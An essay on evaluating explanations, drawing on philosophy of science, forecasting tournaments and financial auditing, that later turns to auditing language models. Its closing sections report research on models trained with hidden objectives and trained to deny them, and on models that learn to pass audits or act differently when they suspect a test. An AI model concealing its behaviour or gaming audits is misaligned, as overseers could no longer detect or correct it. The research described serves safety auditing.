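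Dellsén suggests that scientists might not favour prediction because predictors have a motive to make the data agree with their theory, while someone fitting a theory to known data can change the theory instead. One telescope in Brazil produced photographs of the 1919 eclipse that seemed to contradict Einstein, and the astronomers discarded them because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks they were right, but a reader who wasn't there has to trust their judgment. Gregor Mendel's laws predicted three yellow peas for every green one, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher thought the results across Mendel's experiments were too close to the predictions to be honest, though he suspected an assistant rather than Mendel. Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, credits Francis Bacon with a similar worry four centuries ago. Bacon wanted people to observe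 before they formed a hypothesis, so that attachment to it would not bias them.

Dellsén measures the effect by weighting a hypothesis's probability by how far we trust the data:

P(H) = P(H | data accurate) × P(accurate) + P(H | data inaccurate) × P(inaccurate)

Suppose a hypothesis is 80% probable if the data are accurate and 30% probable if they aren't. If we are 98% sure of accommodated data but only 93% sure of predicted data, the hypothesis is 79% probable with the accommodated data and 76.5% with the predicted data. The real difference in trust is unknown, though in surveys about 2% of scientists admit to fabricating or altering data. The advantage of accommodated data almost disappears when the person judging the hypothesis collected the data herself.

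### Judging the predictor or judging the theory

Barnes shifted the question from how a theorist built a theory to why she endorses it. In his example, Eva is deciding whether to believe a theory. Peter publicly endorses it without relying on a certain observation that it implies, while Alex wouldn't endorse it without that observation. If Eva respects Peter, his endorsement suggests that he has some other reason for it, even if she doesn't know what it is. When the observation then turns out as the theory implies, it supports Peter's background beliefs as well as the theory. Alex's endorsement doesn't give Eva this extra support.

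The review finds the last step fairly convincing but not the first. Peter may just be more inclined to believe the theory than Alex is, and scientists have often endorsed theories on too little evidence. The objection is stronger for a language model, which can state an explanation with complete confidence whether or not it has any reason to. Its endorsement is therefore weak evidence until it has a record of success.

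Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, wants to abandon the distinction between prediction and accommodation. One difficulty he raises is that predictivism makes ignorance a virtue, because a theorist would do better not to know some of the evidence. He also argues that competition weakens the link between successful prediction and truth, because if enough people propose enough theories over a long enough time, some will succeed without being true. Similarly, if 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about one will get them all right by chance.

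In place of novelty, Syrjänen proposes four "predictive virtues" that belong to the theory itself. They are, roughly, veridicality (whether its predictions are true), specificity (how precise they are), scope (how much they cover) and counterfactual depth (whether they extend to what would happen if things were different). Explanation C of the loan model does well on all four, and it would do just as well if the model had written it after seeing every application. This is a strong point in favour of the proposal when someone can check the predictions over the whole range of cases. Someone who has seen only a few decisions has to estimate how the explanation would do on the rest, and it still helps to know whether the explanation was written before or after the decisions it fits.

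### Explanations given after the act

The loan model refuses the applicant who earns £31,000 before it explains why, so its explanation is an accommodation of that decision. "Because of her postcode" fits the refusal, but so does "because her savings were too low", and a model that invented its reasons would also produce one that fits. As with Maher's accommodator, the fit is no evidence that the model has a reliable way of identifying why it acts as it does.

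Hitchcock and Sober would distrust Annie in circumstances that are normal when a model explains itself. A reader rarely knows how the model arrived at its explanation, and nobody can count the parameters in an explanation like "I weighed her whole financial picture". A long prompt also contains hundreds of details, so the model can nearly always find one that sounds relevant to give as its reason.

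Decisions that were already known when an explanation was written can still support it if they rule out most of the alternatives. Suppose the model has accepted one application and refused another that is identical except for the postcode. An explanation that cites the postcode has good support even if it was written to fit both decisions, because savings and income are the same in both applications and cannot account for the difference. A single refusal gives weaker support because it rules out so few alternatives.

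An explanation's predictions count only for decisions that weren't used to build it. If the postcode was the reason for a refusal, the model should also refuse someone from the same postcode who earns £45,000. Karl Popper held that only risky predictions count, meaning ones we would expect to fail if we didn't have the theory. Predicting refusal carries little risk if the model refuses nine applicants in ten, because a reader who always predicts it has a 35% chance of being right about all ten applicants in a random sample, even without an explanation. If the model refuses half of applicants, that chance falls to about one in 1,024. The best tests are applicants whom a reader without the explanation would expect the model to accept.

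Success on new cases directly supports the general rule, but only indirectly supports the explanation of the original refusal. The model might use postcodes and still have refused this applicant for another reason, such as an error in her form. In Lange's terms, "it refuses people from this postcode, and that is why it refused her" could be an arbitrary conjunction. A tester can check the second half by resubmitting her application with only the postcode changed.

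Test cases can also become less useful as they are used. If a developer collects 1,000 explanations and keeps the one that did best on ten decisions, that explanation may have won by luck, like the best of the 1,000 coin guessers. Nobody wrote it to fit those ten decisions, but the developer chose it because it fitted them, so they are no longer an independent test. The same happens gradually when training repeatedly rewards a model on one set of cases.

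A fit found afterwards does the most damage when people hide the order of events. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who privately runs an experiment, adjusts her theory to the result, and then announces that result as a prediction. A model is in the same position if it has access to the test applications and its own decisions on them before it writes its explanation, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone. The tester can avoid this by recording the explanation before choosing the applications.

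## How forecasters are scored, and what happens to their reasons

Organizers of forecasting contests also record all of people's predictions before anyone knows the outcome, and score them afterwards. Most buyers of forecasts have never asked for this. In Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock describe how Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate, discovered during the Second World War that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts for planning. Gardner and Tetlock complain that governments and companies still spend huge sums on forecasts and very little on checking them. Without scores, a buyer can only go by the forecaster's reputation.

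### Calibration and the two main scores

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals studied. Gardner and Tetlock attribute this to the forecasters' habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after quick, clear feedback.

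A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about particular days. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. Someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. A colleague who says 90% on a fifth of the days and 15% on the others is also perfectly calibrated if it rains on 90% of the first group and 15% of the second. The colleague is far more useful because she can tell wet days from dry ones, an ability researchers call discrimination.

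The Brier score measures both abilities at once. For a yes-or-no question it is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. In the rainy town, the first forecaster averages 0.21 and her colleague 0.12.

The Brier score also makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, her expected penalty is

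p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on what she believes, and the second is zero only if she reports that belief. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. The simplest penalty, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not proper. The table shows the expected penalty under each rule for someone who believes the probability is 0.7, with the logarithmic score's sign reversed to make it a penalty.

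| Stated probability | Plain distance | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under plain distance, she does best by claiming to be certain. Under the other two, she does best by saying 0.7.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most over rare events. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it a 0.01% chance both get a Brier penalty of about 1, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock recalled that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning, while the most overconfident had given her 95% or 98%. All of them favoured the loser, but the Brier penalty was 0.49 for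 a 70% forecast and 0.96 for a 98% forecast.

### Tetlock's experts

For almost twenty years, until 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism. They made predictions inside and outside their own fields, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. In the basic method described in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of his 2005 book of the same name, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. The total is about 28,000 predictions in some accounts and more than 82,000 in others, probably because the larger figure counts each prediction's three probabilities separately.

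The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* reports that Tetlock first looked for differences in accuracy between experts with and without doctorates, policy experience or access to classified information, and found none. Gardner and Tetlock say that expertise has diminishing returns beyond about the level of an attentive newspaper reader.

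Experts' accuracy did vary with their style of thinking. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects, often called things "certain" or "impossible", and were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes drew on many sources and methods and often qualified what they said. The hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing would have. The foxes did slightly better than random guessing, and sometimes slightly better than the simple rules.

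Experts who reasoned like foxes were also less famous. Tetlock found that experts who habitually weighed one side against the other tended to be less overconfident (r = .37) and less in the limelight (r = .28). These correlations are modest, since r is 0 when two things have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. They also connect fame with a style of argument, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of fame with accuracy would be. Tetlock thought the influence ran both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. A producer who books the guest with the most confident story is judging explanations by how well they fit intuition, and will tend to book hedgehogs.

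Tetlock tried several other traits before he settled on thinking style, so the pattern needed testing on new forecasts. Later research did some of that testing.

### What the tournaments added

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament with five competing teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Over four seasons the project tested training, teamwork and ways of combining forecasts, and identified unusually accurate people, whom it called superforecasters.

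The tournament showed that forecasting skill lasts. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an average correlation of .70 between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next. Some of this correlation may reflect consistent effort, because the measure gave more weight to people who answered more questions. Even so, a season of scores predicted later accuracy much better than anything Tetlock had found in the experts' credentials.

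The tournament also produced 424,764 written rationales, in which forecasters explained their numbers. Karvetski and colleagues described 60 patterns of reasoning and predicted whether each would correlate with better or worse accuracy. They then used a language model, GPT-4o, to look for the patterns in 55,463 rationales. As predicted, extreme confidence and oversimplification, both hedgehog habits, correlated with worse forecasting. Of the 36 patterns with a clear relationship to a forecaster's accuracy over a season, 34 correlated in the predicted direction.

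### Right for the wrong reasons

A forecaster's score depends only on the probability she gave and what happened. If two forecasters give a coup the same low probability, one because the army is loyal and the other because the generals hate each other, they get the same score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that a forecaster can be accurate with a bad theory, or inaccurate despite correctly identifying the forces at work.

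Scoring can even discourage people from giving reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues prove this in a model where experts report one after another to a supervisor, and each expert's reward increases with how much her report improves the supervisor's forecast. If the supervisor trusts the experts, he adopts their probabilities whether or not they explain them. A self-interested expert therefore leaves out the explanation, because writing it takes effort and brings no extra reward.

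The supervisor then loses information he needs. Suppose he starts at 50%, and two analysts each tell him that the evidence they have seen makes an event 70% likely. If their evidence is independent, he should multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and conclude that the event is about 84% likely. If both read the same newspaper article, he should conclude that it is 70% likely. The analysts report the same numbers in either case, so he needs their reasons to know which calculation to use.

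### Do persuasive reasons improve forecasts?

During the last season of the tournament, forecasters rated the usefulness of one another's rationales on a five-point scale. Karvetski and colleagues compared 58,104 of these ratings with the accuracy of the accompanying forecasts and found a correlation of only .07. The ratings correlated much more strongly (.62) with the square root of the rationale's word count, though length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Raters also took little notice of extreme confidence, one of the best signs of a poor forecast. A composite score based on GPT-4o's 60 patterns correlated better with accuracy (.23) than the ratings did.

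GPT-4o had an advantage in that comparison because it saw the forecaster's probability along with the rationale, while the human raters saw only the rationale. It may also have learned during training how events of 2011 to 2015 turned out. In a second study, the questions resolved in 2025, after the model's training data ended. People's ratings of helpfulness in that study had a correlation of .19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, slightly higher than the composite score's .16. All these correlations are low partly because outcomes involve luck, and even a sound forecast of 10% will look bad one time in ten. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged over at least ten rationales by the same person, the correlations in the second study rose to .33 for ratings and .46 for the composite score.

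Both measures were better at picking out weak forecasters than at ranking good ones, and intuition has roughly the same limit when judging explanations. Neither measure shows that the written reasons produced the forecast. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale may be written afterwards to justify it. The composite score would also be easy to game if forecasters were rewarded for it. Forecasters randomly assigned to a course in probability wrote rationales with more statistical reasoning, and someone who cared only about the score could learn to write that way without forecasting any better.

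A more direct test is whether a rationale helps its readers. Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, studied rationales that the Good Judgment Project had shown as tips to forecasters on a separate platform. They measured each tip's average rating, how often readers changed their forecasts after seeing it, and whether those changes improved accuracy.

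| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rating and how often readers changed their forecasts | .45 |
| Rating and whether the changes helped | .01 |
| How often readers changed their forecasts and whether the changes helped | .06 |

People acted on the tips they liked, but those tips did not improve their forecasts any more than other tips did. Tips that changed readers' minds without helping them tended to contain quotations, numbers and proper names. Tips that did help contained more adverbs and more words such as "though" and "whereas", as foxes' writing does. The correlations with benefit are probably too low, because many tips had changed only one forecast, and a single change can help or hurt by luck. A statistical model of the tips' wording could still partly predict their benefit, with a correlation of .21 on tips that had changed more than three forecasts, while length predicted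 almost nothing.

### Paying for reasons that help

Karger and colleagues propose scoring a rationale by how much it improves its readers' Brier scores. If a reader moves from *p* to *p* + Δ and the outcome is *y*, the rationale earns

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

averaged over everyone who reads it. A rationale that moves a reader from 0.5 to 0.65 earns about 0.13 if the event happens and loses about 0.17 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.7, it earns 0.0375 on average, so the formula does reward moving people towards the truth. But it punishes this good rationale three times in ten. A forecaster who always wrote rationales of this quality would need more than 50 independent questions before her average was clearly above zero. Extra readers of the same rationale would hardly help, because they all share one outcome.

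A good argument also earns no credit under the formula if readers ignore it. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and superforecasters to explain their estimates of threats to humanity, and gave them incentives to share their best arguments. After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

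Srinivasan and colleagues propose instead that the supervisor commit to ignoring any report without a rationale. If the payments cover the effort of writing one, experts who trust one another to be truthful can then do no better than to report their true beliefs and reasons. The incentive is strict only for beliefs, however, because an expert rewarded for a single prediction would be paid just as much for an invented rationale that leads to the same number.

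Their remedy is to reward the expert for the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts too. Later experts use the rationale to work out which of their own information is new, so a false one leads them to count something twice or leave it out. This is a mathematical result about ideally rational people, so it does not show how well real experts would respond. It does suggest testing reasons by checking whether they help with predictions other than the one they were given for.

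### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as leading human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer round by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding weaker bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind.

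Other comparisons gave similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Bots finished first and second in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

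These results are about numerical forecasts, but some AI forecasters also publish their reasoning. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts the written reasoning of three of them beside forecasts from experts and the public. A bot's good record is a reason to rely on its probabilities, but it does not show that the reasoning produced them, or that a reader would forecast better after reading it. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with tips and measuring accuracy instead of ratings.

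### Gaming a forecast score

The simplest trick for getting a nearly perfect Brier score is to choose easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* observes that even a 100% success rate on such questions is unimpressive, so the only fair test is to compare forecasters with one another. The tournament's seasonal score did this by subtracting each forecaster's penalty from the average penalty on the same question, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the penalties varied. Forecasting the sunrise adds nothing to a forecaster's score because everyone does well on it. To prevent forecasters from waiting until a question had become easy, the organizers gave each one the median penalty for every day before their first forecast.

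When only the winner gets a prize, exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of winning it. A proper scoring rule makes honesty best for a forecaster's *expected* score, but someone trying to come first needs an unusually good score and may not mind risking an unusually bad one. Suppose 100 people forecast ten unrelated events, each with a true probability of 0.7. Ninety-nine of them say almost exactly 0.7 every time, and one says 1.0. His expected total penalty is 3.0, against 2.1 for the others, but he has about a 15% chance of beating them all, which happens if at least nine of the events occur. The others share the remaining 85%, so each has less than a 1% chance of winning.

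Organizers can avoid this by paying in proportion to scores, or by holding a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning rises in proportion to her score. Asking more questions also helps. With 100 events, the exaggerator needs at least 86 to happen, and his chance of winning falls below one in a thousand.

Forecasters can also score well by copying the crowd, which is safer than exaggerating. In the tournament, someone who always copied the median of the previous 11 forecasts would have been slightly more accurate than average. *The Copier Line* finds the same problem on ForecastBench, where 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price that the benchmark had shown them. A copier can have an excellent record without knowing anything about the questions, and if enough people copy, the crowd's forecast stops gaining information.

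One remedy for copying the crowd's forecast is to hide it until people have submitted their own. Another is a market scoring rule, which pays each forecaster the difference between her score and the previous forecast's score, so someone who copies the previous forecast earns zero.

Copying is harder to prevent on questions whose answers nobody will know for decades. For these questions, Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring, in which each of two teams of proven forecasters predicts the other team's median forecast. The teams get quick feedback, but they could also score well by agreeing on an answer in advance or by both choosing an obvious number. Organizers therefore have to assign people to teams at random and keep the teams apart. Even then, two teams with the same misconception would both get good scores.

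A forecast can make itself come true. Gardner and Tetlock describe an Egyptian in Cairo in 2011 deciding whether to join a protest, which would be safe only if many others went too. A trusted forecast of a huge crowd could have produced one. Similarly, suppose a famous analyst thinks a bank has a 50% chance of failing if she stays quiet. If she privately forecasts 0.5, her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she instead announces 0.9, and frightened depositors raise the probability to 0.9, her forecast becomes accurate and her expected penalty falls to 0.09. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, so it does not apply here.

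Organizers can keep forecasts sealed until the question is settled, though nobody can then use them to make decisions. They can also exclude questions that forecasters can influence. A developer who scores a model's explanation of its own behaviour by its predictions cannot exclude them, because the model produces the behaviour and could change it to match the explanation.

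## How auditors test an explanation

Company managers are in a similar position to a model that explains itself. They influence the results, prepare the accounts, and explain anything in them that looks odd. Auditors must decide whether to believe these explanations, though they usually know less about the business than the managers. One of their main tools is the analytical procedure, in which the auditor estimates what a figure should be and compares the estimate with the accounts.

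The international standard for this is *ISA 520*, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is now revising. Comments on the IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 520 (Revised) Analytical Procedures* (2026) close on 15 December 2026. The American counterpart is the PCAOB's *AS 2305*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The steps are much the same in both:

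1. The auditor forms an expectation of the figure from data she has reason to trust.
2. She sets a threshold, the largest difference she will accept without investigating.
3. She compares the expectation with the accounts.
4. If the difference is over the threshold, she asks the managers to explain it.
5. She looks for other evidence that their explanation is true, and does further tests if it isn't or if they have none.

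### An example with rents

The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 520 Analytical Procedures* (2021), the Australian version of ISA 520, gives rent from a block of flats as a case where this works well. Suppose a company lets 120 flats. The auditor finds from the leases in force in January that the rent is £900 a month, and from a letting agent that 5% of flats stand empty. She expects an income of

120 × £900 × 12 × 0.95 = £1,231,200

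and sets a threshold of £40,000. The accounts show £1,340,000, which is £108,800 too much. The managers explain that they raised rents by 10% on 1 July.

The explanation is plausible, but the auditor can check whether it accounts for enough of the difference. A 10% rise for half the year adds 5% to the annual total, or £61,560. That leaves £47,240 unexplained, which is still over the threshold. She can also check whether the monthly figures rise in July.

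| Rent received per month | If rents rose in July | In the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | £102,600 | £102,600 |
| July to November | £112,860 | £102,600 |
| December | £112,860 | £211,400 |

The managers' explanation accounts for more than half of the annual difference but is wrong about six of the twelve months. The auditor now needs to see the paperwork for December. The PCAOB notes that monthly figures generally reveal more than annual ones, and figures for each location reveal more than company-wide ones, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total.

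Rent is easy to predict because it depends on a few stable quantities. Spending on advertising or research is harder to predict because managers can change it whenever they like. A vague expectation can't expose a wrong figure, so an auditor who expected rent of between £1 million and £1.5 million would have found nothing to ask about.

### Why the order matters

Guidance from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, warns auditors not to calculate the difference first and then let it influence the expectation and the threshold. If the auditor had started from the £1,340,000, she might have assumed that every flat was let, expected £1,296,000, and decided that £50,000 was a reasonable threshold. The difference would then have been £44,000, and she would have had no reason to ask about December. Neither choice looks outrageous by itself, but she would have fitted her test to the accounts,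 possibly without noticing.

Hearing the managers' explanation too early could do the same damage, because an auditor who already believed in the July increase would probably have included it in her expectation.

### Who chooses the evidence

An expectation is less independent when it relies on the managers' own data. If the managers had supplied the vacancy rate, they could have chosen one that made the reported rents look correct. The AUASB therefore treats information from independent sources outside the company as potentially more reliable. For information from inside the company, the PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether it came from people other than those responsible for the figure. Auditors may still use data that managers prepared if they satisfy themselves that it was prepared properly.

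Analytical procedures can miss fraud even when the data is good, because managers who can override the company's controls can adjust several figures together so that the usual relationships between them still hold. For this reason the PCAOB considers them poorly suited on their own to detecting fraud, and unlikely to be sufficient wherever there is a significant risk of misstatement. The auditor also has to examine individual transactions, such as the tenants' payments shown on the bank's own statements.

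A plausible explanation isn't always enough for an auditor. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 14*, she must do more work if managers' answers seem implausible, imprecise, not detailed enough to be useful or inconsistent with other evidence. She must also corroborate answers that seem fine, at least when they concern significant and unusual items.

### Auditors and plausible wrong answers

An auditor makes what Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review*, calls a Type II error when she accepts an innocent explanation but something is wrong. In auditing, this is more dangerous than rejecting a true explanation, because she stops looking. If she rejects a true explanation, she will usually discover her mistake when she does the extra tests.

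In two experiments reported in *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, Koonce (1990) showed auditors an unusual change in a company's gross margin, the share of sales revenue left after paying for the goods sold, along with a possible cause that involved no error. Auditors asked to explain in writing how that cause could have produced the change came to believe in it more, while auditors asked to write a case against it came to believe in it less. The writing changed their beliefs even though it added no evidence about the company.

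Some auditors wrote both a case for the managers' explanation and a case against it. Koonce had predicted that whichever they wrote first would have more influence, but the results suggested that the second did. The auditors also found it significantly harder to start with the case against. If the order effect is real, which Koonce thought other studies should check, an auditor should write the case against last. She should also be wary when she documents why she accepts an explanation, because writing the reasons down may make her surer of it. The same could happen to people who rate a model's self-explanations if the developer asks them to write down why each one seems right.

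Asking auditors for as many alternative explanations as possible may not help. Thibodeau, Rose and colleagues (2019), in *Analytical Procedures*, cite research outside accounting in which generating many explanations made biases worse, and suggest that it may make auditors more attached to the client's explanation. One conceivable reason is that a tenth alternative is hard to think of, and the difficulty makes the first explanation look better than it is. There is better evidence for making a single serious attempt to argue against the explanation.

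### Auditing games

Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a language model's behaviour, which makes explanations of it hard to check. Koonce's experiments avoided this problem because an experimenter can write a case in which the innocent explanation is false. In an auditing game, researchers get around it by training a model to have a hidden objective or habit, then asking investigators who don't know what it is to find it.

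In 2025, Marks and colleagues asked investigators to find the one hidden objective behind dozens of odd habits in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which the model pursued high scores in training instead of what the scores were for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded.

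People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench instead uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, some on example conversations showing it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained all the models, by a weaker or a stronger method, not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

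The investigator could write up to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before naming ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of the ten was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. Even with a generous ten guesses, success was far from certain.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
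| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with a helper model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what a user would write, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Answers whose first words the helper had chosen | 51.6% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers given while software pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools all made the model produce text outside its usual role of answering questions. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator using ordinary chat rarely noticed this. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic. With this hint, the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two of these models.

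The helper mattered as much as the tool. Without the helper, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator hardly used them. It never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

Some tools hindered investigators, much as managers can mislead an auditor. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who didn't, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Pushing models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator, so auditors need to corroborate confessions as much as denials.

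Good evidence didn't always lead investigators to the right explanation. One model became peppier as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Both explanations fit a few cheerful replies, but they predict different behavior in a long conversation where the user wants nothing in particular. Investigators could have distinguished them by testing the model in such a conversation.

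Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions, but 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. With the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

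It is unclear which of these figures, if any, applies to behaviour that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in ordinary training. Auditing games are good for comparing tools and exposing bad ones, but a high score is weak evidence that an audit of a real model would find the behaviours that matter.

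### Turning internal activity into text

Financial auditors can read a bank statement that the managers didn't write. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer, but people can't read those directly. A natural language autoencoder translates them. One copy of the model turns an activation into a passage of text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure the match as

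1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A pair that always rebuilt the average activation would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The pairs began at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept it readable by first training the pair on ordinary summaries and then penalizing it for drifting away from them. The text's general themes are usually right, but it still contains inventions, such as a quotation about a white jacket that isn't in the original.

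The researchers treat the translated text much as an auditor treats a manager's answer, as a lead to check against the records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The translated activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. Those records would have been equally good evidence without the translation tool, but the researchers might not have known to look for them.

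In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI investigators with this tool played the game with the chocolate-loving model. Without seeing its training data, they found its hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for investigators with other interpretability tools. This is an improvement, but most attempts still failed, and in an audit of a natural behaviour nobody would know which attempts had succeeded. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing individual neurons before and after extra training also helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

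Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, but now concentrates on safety work that should produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so auditors learn less by reading it. Lindsey also reports that a full account has proved difficult, while translating model activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

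### Rewarding a model for passing audits

Using audits as a training reward would take a lot of compute. If a developer scored 500 explanations at each training step, and each required an investigation as long as those in AuditBench, the investigators would write 12.5 million tokens per step. Most of the 500 verdicts would not show which part of an explanation was wrong.

The reward would also go to models that still had the hidden behaviour. Investigators missed it 78% of the time in the hardest group of AuditBench models, so such models would usually pass. Training would then favour anything that made detection less likely, whether the model lost the behaviour or hid it.

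Sheshadri and colleagues showed that a model can learn to pass an interview about its behaviour without changing that behaviour. They used an automated questioner to draw out admissions, had another model rewrite the replies to remove them, and trained their models on the rewritten versions. The stronger method also penalized the original admissions. Afterwards the models admitted to their behaviours far less often but still had them. The researchers had deliberately included examples of the behaviours in the training to preserve them, so the result doesn't prove that every reward for passing audits would have this effect.

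An audit is much more valuable if it plays no part in training, because the model has had no chance to adapt to it. It can also be slow, since a developer needs it only a few times for each model. Suppose 5% of a model's self-explanations are false in a way that a careful audit would detect. An auditor who examines 60 randomly chosen explanations has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. But if the developer retrains the model after every failure until it passes, the audit indirectly becomes part of training.

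### How audits can fail against someone who expects them

The 95% figure holds only if the auditor chooses at random. A company that knows which branches the auditor will visit can keep those branches in order, and one that knows the threshold can keep each misstatement below it. A model that gave honest explanations only on the kinds of question auditors usually ask would do well in audits and mislead everyone else. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if developers keep fixing the faults that one set of questions reveals, the remaining faults will be the ones those questions miss.

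The other weakness is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, the translated activations showed signs that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations with users. The tool that translates the activations sometimes invents things, and nobody can check its output against what the model actually represented. But the rates were higher in tests than in real use, as one would expect if they measured something real, and they fell when researchers made the tests more realistic.

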